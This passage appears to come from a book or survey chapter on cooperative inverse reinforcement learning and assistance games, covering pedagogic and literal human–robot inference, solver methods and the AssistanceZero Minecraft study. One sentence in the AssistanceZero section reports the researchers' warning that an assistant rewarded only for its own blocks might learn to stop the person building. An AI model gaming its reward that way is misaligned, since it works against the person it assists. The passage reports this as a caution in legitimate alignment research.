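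Theorem 2 extends Ramachandran and Amir's averaging result to the deployment phase. It shows that the robot's best policy is the one that earns the most reward for the mean $\theta$ of its belief. That mean depends on the policy the robot attributes to the person. If the robot knew that the person made one of each whenever $\theta$ lay between 1/3 and 2/3, it would infer from two staples that $\theta$ was below 1/3, and it would act as if $\theta$ were 1/6 instead of 1/4.

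IRL fits into this picture as a best response, the policy that earns most against a fixed policy of the other player. If the person really does behave as an expert, the robot can do no better than to infer $\theta$ by IRL and act on the mean. Theorem 3 concerns the person's reply. Write $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy and $\mathrm{br}(\pi)$ for a best response to $\pi$. Then there are apprenticeship games in which

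$$\mathrm{br}\big(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)\big)\neq\pi^E.$$

The theorem means that a person who knows the robot is running IRL may do better by not behaving as IRL assumes. The stationery example proves it, since the person with $\theta=0.49$ should make one of each.

How far from 0.5 does this extend? Counting both players' output, the person is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. These are worth $92(1-\theta)$, 51 and $92\theta$. (The middle option is worth 51 to everyone, because $51\theta+51(1-\theta)=51$.) The person should switch from two staples to one of each when

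$$92(1-\theta)=51,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{41}{92}\approx 0.446.$$

By symmetry, they should switch to two paperclips at $51/92\approx 0.554$.

If the robot learns that people follow this new rule, its behaviour doesn't change. From two staples, it now infers a mean of about 0.22, for which 90 staples are still best, and from one of each it still infers a mean of 0.5. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The expert and the IRL robot were not in equilibrium, because the human could gain by changing policy.

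Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the human and robot together earn 69.00 if the human behaves as an expert and 69.27 if the human teaches. They would earn 69.28 if the robot knew $\theta$ from the start. Teaching therefore removes nearly all of the regret, but the regret in this example was small to begin with. All of the gain goes to the 11% of people whose $\theta$ lies in the middle band.

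Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly over ones that earn the most reward. A robot that assumes every demonstration is an expert's will then misread the people trying to help it.

### A robot that expects to be taught

In the stationery game, only the person adapts. The robot still assumes the person is an expert, so when they make one of each item, it concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. This estimate is wrong for almost everyone who makes one of each, but it still leads the robot to make the right items. In other games, the robot also has to change how it interprets the person's actions.

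Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person moves next. The two candidate shapes are a wide one, which needs two more blocks at the side, and a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that takes them for an expert reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, whereas someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time, since either block could go first. If the robot gave the wide shape a probability of $b$ beforehand, it now gives it

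$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ starts at 0.2, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to 1/3. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and completed that. So whenever $b$ starts below 1/3, the person can't get the wide shape whatever they do, even if the robot believes they are perfectly rational.

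A robot that expects to be taught can infer more from the person's move. Someone who wanted the tall shape would prefer to put a block on top, because only the tall shape needs one there and the robot would be less likely to make a mistake. A block at the side therefore implies that the person wants the wide shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of this after one move, whatever it believed at the start. Signaling this way takes no extra move, because the wide shape needs a block at the side anyway.

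In a cooperative game, a person can sometimes best signal what they want to the robot by doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a cooking game in which the person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). At each step, each player prepares one ingredient or waits. In the optimal pair of policies, the robot starts with the meat, which both recipes need. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting prepares no food, but preparing bread or meat would be more likely to confuse the robot. In simulations with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right dish. When the person acted as if alone and the robot used IRL, they made the wrong dish up to half the time.

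### Teaching a robot to find its way

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether teaching helps in a larger problem, where nobody can work out the equilibrium by hand. A simulated person steers a robot from the middle of a grid for the first half of the available time, and the robot steers itself for the second half.

The reward on the grid comes from several *features*, each strongest at one spot and fading with distance. Both players know where the spots are, but only the person knows $\theta$, which gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1, so some spots are attractive and others are worth avoiding. The robot infers the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, choosing weights under which a person would collect, on average, the same feature totals as in the demonstration.

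An expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there. The robot learns where that spot is and little else. A teacher should choose a route that gives the robot a fuller picture, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the best one with the rule

$$\tau^{*}=\arg\max_{\tau}\ \ \phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta\;-\;\eta\,\big\|\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the list of feature totals along the route $\tau$, so the first term is the reward the person collects. The list $\phi_\theta$ holds the average totals the robot would expect from someone with these weights. The second term penalises routes whose totals differ from $\phi_\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much reward the person will give up for clarity. In the illustrated example, the teacher visits both good areas on the map, while the expert visits one.

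"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of reward weights, first with three features and then with ten. The main measure was regret, meaning how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the true weights.

| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Distance between inferred and true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
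| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations cut regret by 98% with three features and by 73% with ten. With ten features, regret fell even though the inferred weights were hardly more accurate than before. The indirect incentive led the teacher to convey the part of the reward function that mattered for the robot's choices, while the robot's estimate of the rest remained wrong. This is another case in which distance between reward parameters is a poor guide to regret.

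(The 2016 paper describes the advantage of teaching as especially large with ten features, which is hard to see in these figures. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell reports that the gap on the secondary measures was larger with three, and takes this to mean that three features are easier to teach.)

Regret under instructive demonstrations also depended on how rational the robot assumed the person to be, and it was lowest at an intermediate level. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any route. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different sets of weights would lead to the same route, so the teacher cannot show it which set is right. A robot that assumes some noise can learn from small differences between routes, much as a few cups of tea revealed how strongly the coffee drinker preferred coffee.

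These results show what teaching could achieve under favourable conditions. The teacher was a program with an exact model of how the robot would interpret each route, and the researchers tuned $\eta$ in advance. A real person would have to guess how the robot learns. The experiment paired this adaptive teacher with a robot that used ordinary IRL and did not account for being taught, so it left the robot's side of the cooperation untested.

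### What the players must already know

CIRL drops the assumption that the person ignores the robot, but it makes several others.

Both players must know the prior, $P_0$. The person with $\theta=0.49$ made one of each because they knew what the robot would conclude from two staples. If the robot had initially believed that $\theta$ was between 0.4 and 0.6, two staples would have implied a mean of 0.45. At that mean, 50 of each (worth 50) narrowly beats 90 staples (worth 49.5), so the person could have made two staples. If the person assumes the robot started with this narrow belief when it actually started with the broad one, they lose 4.08 compared with making one of each.

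The game also assumes that the person knows $\theta$ and that $\theta$ doesn't change. But someone who has just moved to a town with twenty cafés doesn't yet know which they like best. Hadfield-Menell's thesis considers a person like this, who has to learn from experience which of several options is most rewarding, while a robot interprets their choices and acts for them. In some of the best solutions, the person's choices are only a code for the rewards they have seen so far, and the robot can then learn as fast as if it had seen the rewards itself. But if the robot decodes the choices with a different scheme, it can do arbitrarily badly, and in the worst case it picks what the person likes least.

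That danger comes from the most demanding assumption, that the players have agreed on their policies in advance. In the kitchen, "red for coffee, blue for tea" and "blue for coffee, red for tea" are both optimal codes, and the shared reward gives no reason to prefer either one. If the person uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot is certain which drink the person wants but serves the wrong one every morning. Its regret is 10, the maximum. It doesn't see the reward, so it can't tell that anything is wrong. The person could complain, but the robot would have to interpret the complaint too.

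The person and the robot can also get stuck without a code for communicating. If the person puts out mugs at random, the robot has no reason to look at them, and if the robot doesn't look, the person has no reason to choose them carefully. Hadfield-Menell proves that a CIRL game can have this kind of equilibrium, where neither player can improve the outcome by changing policy alone, even though a better pair of policies exists.

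Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that programming both players to follow an agreed policy may not be feasible, because one of them is a person. They left open how two independent players might reach an equilibrium. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this question by letting the human and the assistant learn to coordinate over many rounds.

Without such an agreement, the robot needs another source for $\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b;\theta)$, the human model in its belief update. This model plays the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, so reversing the mug code corresponds to negating the planner. In CIRL, the robot can thus remain uncertain about the reward parameter $\theta$ indefinitely, but it treats the human model, its rule for interpreting the person's actions, as certain.

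The rule need not assume a perfect teammate. Malik and colleagues, for example, relax the requirement that the person be fully rational. A designer could also put any known human bias into $\pi_H$, but someone still has to find out which biases to include. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) say that assistance games are hard to apply outside simple settings partly because they need an accurate model of how users behave.

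## What if the robot misjudges whether it is being taught?

The person in a CIRL game may or may not be trying to teach the robot, and the robot has to guess which. Someone who walks round a lawn may like the path, or may be showing the robot that the grass is off limits. The walk looks the same in both cases, but the robot should infer more from it if the person is teaching.

### Grass and pavement

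In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan arrange the possibilities as a ladder, on which each player responds to the one before:

- the *literal human* simply pursues the goal;
- the *literal robot* assumes that the person is literal, as ordinary IRL does;
- the *pedagogic human* acts so as to teach a literal robot;
- the *pedagogic robot* assumes that the person is pedagogic. (Many papers call this robot *pragmatic*, a term from linguistics.)

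In one example, the robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine but doesn't know whether walking on the grass is. If the grass is fine too, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot assumes the person would certainly do this if the grass were off limits and would do it half the time if it weren't, so it raises the probability of "off limits" to 2/3. A pedagogic robot becomes certain, because it assumes a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. If the human is in fact teaching, the literal robot is less confident than it should be. The pedagogic robot goes wrong when the human is literal, because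 such a person takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed, and the robot then becomes certain that it isn't.

To put a price on these mistakes, let a shortcut over the grass be worth 4 if the grass is fine and cost 1 if it is off limits. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot still takes the shortcut, because a 1/3 chance of gaining 4 outweighs a 2/3 chance of losing 1. The pedagogic robot stays off. If the grass is fine half the time, the average payoffs are:

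| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 2 | 1 |
| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |

### Soup or salad

The attraction of the pedagogic robot is how well it can do with a person who matches it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, follow the ladder to the point where another rung would change nothing. Their human is noisily rational, but the value $Q$ that guides each choice includes what the robot will do once it has updated its belief $b$:

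$$\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)\big).$$

This formula and the robot's belief update depend on each other. How the robot should interpret an action depends on how likely the person is to choose it, which in turn depends on how the robot will interpret it. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step of the task to find policies for the person and the robot that are consistent with each other. They assume that the person can tell roughly what the robot believes, and treat the person's misjudgements of that belief as part of the noise.

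In Fisac and colleagues' simulated kitchen, as in Hadfield-Menell's, waiting can be the best signal. The person wants soup, the robot starts out thinking they want salad, and only salad needs spinach. When the person waits instead of adding spinach, the pedagogic robot infers soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but never learns that the person wants soup. With four recipes and $\beta=5$, a pedagogic human and a pedagogic robot cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal human and a literal robot. At $\beta=1$, where the person chooses less reliably, the figures were 29% and 24%, so the benefit depends on the person choosing fairly reliably. Fisac and colleagues changed both players at once, so these figures don't show how a mismatched pair would perform.

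### Which mistake costs more?

Milli and Dragan prove a general answer. Let $U(H,R)$ be the payoff that a human and a robot earn together, with $H_0$ and $R_0$ for the literal players and $H_1$ and $R_1$ for the pedagogic ones. In any game where both players receive the same payoff,

$$U(H_0,R_1)\ \le\ U(H_0,R_0)\ \le\ U(H_1,R_0)\ \le\ U(H_1,R_1).$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality, starting from the right:

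1. The pedagogic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human, so a literal robot can't do better with that human.
2. The pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
3. The literal robot is a best response to the literal human, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with that human.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The person doesn't have to be rational, because the second step only requires that their attempts to teach don't lower the payoff. The payoff can be the reward earned or the accuracy of the robot's inference.

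This is a neat result, but it compares two robots that face different people, and a designer has to choose one robot for whoever turns up. If a fraction $q$ of people are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot does better on average when

$$q\,\big[U(H_1,R_1)-U(H_1,R_0)\big]\;>\;(1-q)\,\big[U(H_0,R_0)-U(H_0,R_1)\big].$$

On the lawn both brackets equal 0.5, so the pedagogic robot earns more on average if more than half of people teach. In another game the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1. But the chain of inequalities does give the literal robot the better worst case, because it earns at least $U(H_0,R_0)$ with either kind of human, and the pedagogic robot can't earn more than that with a literal human.

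### Real people as teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on real behaviour using data from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues. In the experiment, 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each tile colour (orange, purple or cyan) was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe and earned money for their own points. One group also knew that an observer would watch their route and apply what the observer learned to a different grid, and that they would receive the observer's points as a bonus.

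The people in this second group did teach. They visited a wider range of safe colours and revisited 1.38 squares on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes a literal demonstrator, learned the rewards better from their routes.

Milli and Dragan gave the routes to a literal robot and a pedagogic robot and counted how often each one's best guess among the eight reward functions was right. The pedagogic robot did worst with literal people, significantly worse than the literal robot did with teachers, as the theorem predicts. The literal robot was also slightly more accurate with teachers, where the pedagogic robot should have done better, but this difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore show no benefit from the pedagogic assumption, even with people who were trying to teach.

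The pedagogic robot does outperform the literal robot when simulated teachers follow the pedagogic model exactly, so real teachers must depart from the model somehow. Perhaps some of them weren't teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the first group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

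This can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead. Real teachers must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan had the pedagogic robot assume a blend of the two models, but it guessed no better, even though the blend fitted the teachers far better than either model alone.

Human learners seem to cope better with the same demonstrations. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the routes to new participants and told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to teach, which raised their odds of judging a colour correctly by 14%. The effect is small, and the instruction may simply have made people watch more closely. Still, it suggests that the problem is the robot's particular model of teaching more than the idea of looking for teaching. Milli and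 Dragan took the model's settings from this paper, but Ho and colleagues had chosen those settings to make the simulated routes look roughly like human ones and had not tuned them for inference.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

The obvious repair is a model that predicts teachers more accurately. Milli and Dragan show with nine data points that this can backfire. Put in terms of mugs, a person sets out a red, white or blue mug on each of nine mornings. They want coffee on three of them and tea on six, and the robot always starts from even odds. It could use either of two human models:

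| Mug | Mornings, wanting coffee | Mornings, wanting tea | Model A: chance if coffee, if tea | Model B: chance if coffee, if tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 0 | 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 0 |
| White | 1 | 2 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 4 | 0, 2/3 | 0, 1/3 |

The score for a model's predictions is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine mugs, given what the person wanted each time. Model A scores $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3\approx 0.0033$ and model B scores $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5\approx 0.0008$, so A's score is four times as high.

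To score the inferences, multiply the probabilities that the robot gives to the true wish after seeing each mug. Red and blue give the wish away under both models, so only the three white mugs matter. Under A a white mug leaves the odds even, and the score is $(1/2)^3=0.125$. Under B a white mug means tea with probability 2/3, and the score is $(1/3)(2/3)^2\approx 0.148$. The worse predictor makes the better inferences. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, a slip that would reverse the result.)

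Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly, but it loses because the robot's prior is wrong. The robot starts from even odds, although the person wanted tea twice as often as coffee, and B's mistake about white mugs happens to cancel this error. If the robot starts with a probability of 1/3 for coffee, A does better, scoring 0.148 to B's 0.128.

The exactly right model combined with the exactly right prior will give the best inferences on average about what a person wants. But when two models are both imperfect, the one that predicts the person's choices better can still give worse inferences. In the case of the five coffees, the habit model predicted the person's choices better than noisy rationality did but implied nothing about what they wanted.

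### Learning how someone teaches

The robot doesn't have to settle on one assumption in advance. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, let it keep a joint belief about the reward parameter $\theta$ and the person's teaching strategy $\phi$:

$$b'(\theta,\phi)\ \propto\ b(\theta,\phi)\;\pi_H(a_H\mid s;\theta,\phi).$$

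On the lawn, a robot that thinks the person is equally likely to be literal or pedagogic would lower its belief that the grass is fine to 0.2 when the person takes the pavement. That is between the literal robot's 1/3 and the pedagogic robot's 0. If it later sees a sign saying that the grass was fine all along, it can conclude that this person is literal.

Losey and O'Malley simulated people who pointed out one short screw to a robot that had to sort the rest by length. Some picked the screw nearest the cut-off and others picked any short screw. A robot that learned which kind of person it was dealing with made fewer errors over time than one that assumed a single strategy, even if it misjudged at first how common each kind was. But every simulated person followed a strategy that the robot already considered possible. In a separate test on a grid, they added random moves that the robot's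 model didn't include, and the approach still worked. Random moves are only a mild departure from the model, though, and Milli and Dragan's teachers apparently did something systematic that neither model described.

People can also adapt to the robot if they can see how it interprets them. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), Pu, Ellis and colleagues asked 48 people to get a program to reproduce a pattern on a grid by placing a few of the pattern's symbols. After each symbol, the program displayed its guess. A literal version guessed at random among the patterns that fitted the symbols so far. A pedagogic version favoured the patterns that a helpful person would have described with those symbols, so two opposite corners, for example, were often enough to convey a whole rectangle. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pedagogic version.

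The advantage was even larger in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023), in which 30 people used examples to convey text-matching rules. When participants could give only strings that fitted the rule, they succeeded 95% of the time with a pedagogic program and 51% with a literal one.

These studies are good evidence that people can work with a pedagogic interpreter. But they don't test the hard part of the problem, which is telling whether a person is teaching. Everything a participant did, such as placing symbols on a scratch grid, was a message to the program, whereas most people who make coffee in front of a robot are not trying to teach it.

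### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the literal robot also has a serious fault, even though it has looked like the cautious choice so far. In the block-building example, its belief $b$ in the wide shape can rise only to $2b/(1+b)$ after the person's move, so a person who wants that shape won't get it if $b$ starts below 1/3.

The lawn has the same ceiling, since $b=1/2$ gives 2/3. More generally, suppose that a person working alone would have $k$ equally good moves for the true goal and $m$ for its only rival, and that they make a move that suits both. A literal robot's belief in the true goal then reaches at most

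$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b+k\,(1-b)}.$$

The limit applies to one move. Each additional walk on the pavement would double the literal robot's odds that the grass is off limits, but the person in the block task doesn't get another move.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the limit by having the robot go through the levels of reasoning once. For each possible goal, the robot works out what a literal human would do. It then works out what a literal robot would believe after each move and how it would respond, allowing for occasional slips. Finally, it calculates which move would be best for a person who foresees those responses, and interprets the real person's move accordingly.

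The slips turn out to be essential. Let each correctly placed block be worth 1 and each wrong one −1, let $b$ be 0.2, and let the imagined robot choose by the noisy-rationality formula with $\beta=1$. The person's moves are then worth:

| Person's move | If they want the wide shape | If they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Block at the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The imagined robot slips less after a block on top, so that move is worth more to someone who wants the tall shape. If it never slipped, both moves would be worth 2 to them, and a block at the side would no longer rule out the tall shape.

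The method relies on a fairly small difference in value, so it needs a person who notices such differences. By the same formulas, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to only 0.31 if the robot assumes that the person's $\beta$ is 1. The belief rises to 0.71 at $\beta=5$ and to 0.95 at $\beta=10$.

The method finds an optimal pair of policies in what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call *action-separable* games. In these games, the moves that are best for one goal are never best for another, and the person can signal the goal without losing reward, since a fully informed robot could still reach the best possible outcome after the person's move. The stationery game doesn't qualify, because the person gives up a little reward to teach. Nor does the choice between a red and a blue mug, where the ladder starts from a person who picks at random and never gets past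 that step. Each goal needs its own move, so a game with ten possible goals must have at least ten distinguishable moves to qualify.

In the block-building test, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compared the two robots over a range of starting beliefs and values of $\beta$. The literal robot's belief levelled off at $2b/(1+b)$, while the pedagogic robot's approached certainty as $\beta$ rose, even from a starting belief of 0.01. They calculated these results from the human model, without participants, so the test confirms the mathematics but can't show whether people would send these signals.

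### Robustness or control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pedagogic robot responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of them is right, and so gives them more control over the outcome. The two positions sound opposed, but both hold in the block game. With $b=0.2$, the pairs earn:

| Pair | If the person wants the wide shape | If they want the tall shape | Average |
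|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot, pedagogic human | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Literal robot, either human | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pedagogic robot, literal human | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages match Milli and Dragan's ranking. With literal people, the literal robot leads by 1.6 to 1.2, but it achieves that lead by failing everyone who wants the wide shape.

That lead also depends on the robot being right that only 20% of people want the wide shape. If the true share is $w$ and everyone is literal, the literal robot earns $2(1-w)$ on average and the pedagogic robot earns $1+w$, so the pedagogic robot does better whenever $w$ is above 1/3, even though it wrongly assumes that everyone is teaching. Milli and Dragan's theorem covers the literal robot's mistakes about how people act, but not its mistakes about what they are likely to want.

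Someone who wanted the tall shape and began at the side can get it from the pedagogic robot next time by beginning on top, whereas someone who wants the wide shape has no move that will get it from the literal robot. Being able to change the result this way is most useful to people who use a robot repeatedly and can see what it does. For a robot that learns from a single recorded demonstration, or from people who don't know it is watching, the literal assumption looks safer.

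Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better overall because people would find them easier to teach. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, however, 77% of participants found the pedagogic program easier than the literal one. The number of symbols participants needed fell by about 0.14 per new pattern with the pedagogic program and 0.04 with the literal one, though the difference between these rates just missed statistical significance.

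## Can good cooperative policies be found, and with what guarantee?

The lawn and the block game are small enough to solve by hand. For larger problems, a computer has to search for the policies, which takes a lot of computation. The robot must plan for every belief it might hold, and the coordinator in the POMDP reduction must choose among instructions whose number grows exponentially with the number of possible wishes.

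Learning what a person wants while helping them is harder than learning first and helping afterwards, but there is reason to try it. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) describe a drawback of learning first in shared autonomy, where a person and a machine work together towards the person's goal. The machine may not be able to predict the goal confidently until the person has almost reached it, when there is little left to help with. A machine that plans under uncertainty can help earlier, for example by moving towards several likely goals at once. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that an assistant in a game of this kind can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning does.

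### Working out the human's reply

The coordinator's problem is hard because she has to consider every decision rule the human might follow. Malik and colleagues noticed that she can skip almost all of them, because the human in a CIRL game knows the state, their own $\theta$ and everything the robot has seen. Once the robot's plan is fixed, the human can calculate which action is best.

A robot plan $\sigma$ consists of an action $a_R$ to take now and a follow-up plan $v(a_H)$ for each thing the human might do. Suppose the solver has already worked out $\alpha_{v(a_H)}(s',\theta)$, the value of each follow-up plan in each state for each wish. The value to the human of doing $a_H$ is then

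$$Q_H(s,\theta,a_H)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R)\;\alpha_{v(a_H)}(s',\theta),$$

and the value of the robot's whole plan is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=R(s;\theta)+\gamma\,\max_{a_H}Q_H(s,\theta,a_H).$$

Suppose the robot plans to make coffee after seeing a red mug and tea after seeing a blue one. A person who wants coffee gets a reward of 1 for putting out the red mug and 0 for the blue, so they put out the red one. The solver derives the rule "red for coffee, blue for tea" without trying the alternatives. With thirty possible wishes there are over a billion rules, but the solver needs only sixty numbers to find the best one for a given plan, one for each mug and wish. The result is still optimal because the two players share a reward, so the best pair of policies must include the human's best reply. Malik and colleagues prove this, and also that the method reduces the computation in each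 step by a factor of $|\mathcal A_H|^{|\Theta|}$.

In the cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new method took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory on a 16 GB computer, while the new method solved six recipes in 0.3 seconds. For both methods, adding ingredients made the problem harder than adding recipes did, probably because each ingredient is another action the human might take, and the robot needs a follow-up plan for each. With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish in two hours, and the new method took five seconds.

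The same trick speeds up approximate solvers. Given an hour of computing on a problem with five ingredients, one such solver found a policy with a value of 0, while the modified version found one with a value of 0.9025, the maximum. The largest kitchen Malik and colleagues solved had about ten billion states. But their kitchens have only a handful of recipes, and they say these problems are far from the real world.

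### People who don't choose the best action

The formula also makes it easy to drop the assumption that the person is rational. Replace the maximum with an average, weighted by how likely the person is to take each action:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=R(s;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H\mid Q_H)\;Q_H(s,\theta,a_H).$$

The solver requires only that the person's action probabilities depend on the $Q$-values. Many models meet this requirement, including noisy rationality and the craving model, in which the person favours the action with the lowest value. The solver will find the best policy for whichever $\pi_H$ the designer supplies, but it cannot detect whether that $\pi_H$ is wrong.

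Malik and colleagues tested how much a robot's success rate drops when it has the wrong model of the person it is helping. They paired four simulated people with four robots in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. The people either taught the robot or ignored it, and either chose perfectly or were noisily rational. Each robot had a model of one of these four kinds of person. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the right dish.

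| The person | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational literal person | Robot expects a noisy literal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational literal person | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy literal person | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The rows differ far more than the columns. What mattered most was whether the person taught, and a designer can't choose that. Three of the four robots averaged between 76% and 77%, so it made almost no difference whether a robot expected teaching, provided that it didn't expect a noisy literal person. (Small gaps in the table probably mean nothing. The robot that expects a rational literal person should be unbeatable with one, yet it scored 70% where another robot scored 74%.)

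Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one programmed to expect teaching and one that used ordinary IRL. Over all the tasks, the robot that expected teaching did only marginally better ($p=0.08$). It did significantly better with five possible recipes, but no better with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. The evidence is thin, as Malik and colleagues acknowledge. Each person attempted the five-recipe task once with each robot, most of them had a technical background, and the experimenters told them which robot was the "student" and which the "observer".

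### Ten to the power of 400 houses

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger game, set in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. They work on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, with ten types of block. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. There are over $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier work on assistance games had considered fewer than 20 goals.

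They simplified the game by fixing a model of the human in advance and looking only for the assistant's best response to it. As Shah and colleagues had shown, this turns the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, the assistant. The modeled human doesn't plan around the assistant's beliefs, so the two aren't an optimal pair in the sense of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, failed even on the simplified problem. An assistant trained with it built 0% of the house, and the best variant Laidlaw and colleagues found built 7%. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. One of the variants rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn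 to keep the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by simulating possible continuations. Simulating a building session requires predicting what the person will do next and how many points each move will earn, and both depend on the hidden plan. So a neural network learns to predict the person's next action and the block that belongs in each cell, and the search uses these predictions. Because the network predicts each cell separately, it doesn't have to list the $10^{400}$ possible houses.

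A simulated human made 200 placements and removals when building a house alone, and 158 when AssistanceZero helped. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the share of the house that was finished rose from 71% to 80%.

### Which human should the assistant train with?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Some were planners that pursued the reward, including one trained with PPO to be approximately noisily rational. Others imitated real people, using 18 sessions recorded with five builders. A third group combined imitation with planning. The table shows one or two models of each kind and how badly each predicted the moves of real people building alone (lower is better).

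| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly noisily rational (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planner (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

When Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with the other human models, those trained with the two pure planners did worst. This counts against noisy rationality, which also poorly described how people built houses. The best assistants had trained with a model that combined imitation with planning, although plain imitation predicted people's moves slightly better. The plain imitation model built too slowly because its small errors accumulated over a session.

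The researchers knew what each builder wanted because they gave each one a house to build and showed it as a transparent blueprint. The recordings therefore paired behaviour with a known goal, like the training tasks of Schwarzer and colleagues. This is a sound way to get around the impossibility theorem, but it works because somebody assigned the goals. It would be harder to record 18 sessions of people pursuing their own goals and be sure what those goals were.

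A model of this kind also assumes that people know what they want from the start, as the builders did. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which of several options was best for them. A robot that correctly modeled how they learned reduced regret for all four imperfect learning strategies tested. But if the robot assumed that they already knew their best option and made only occasional mistakes, its help could leave them worse off than no help.

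### Sixteen builders

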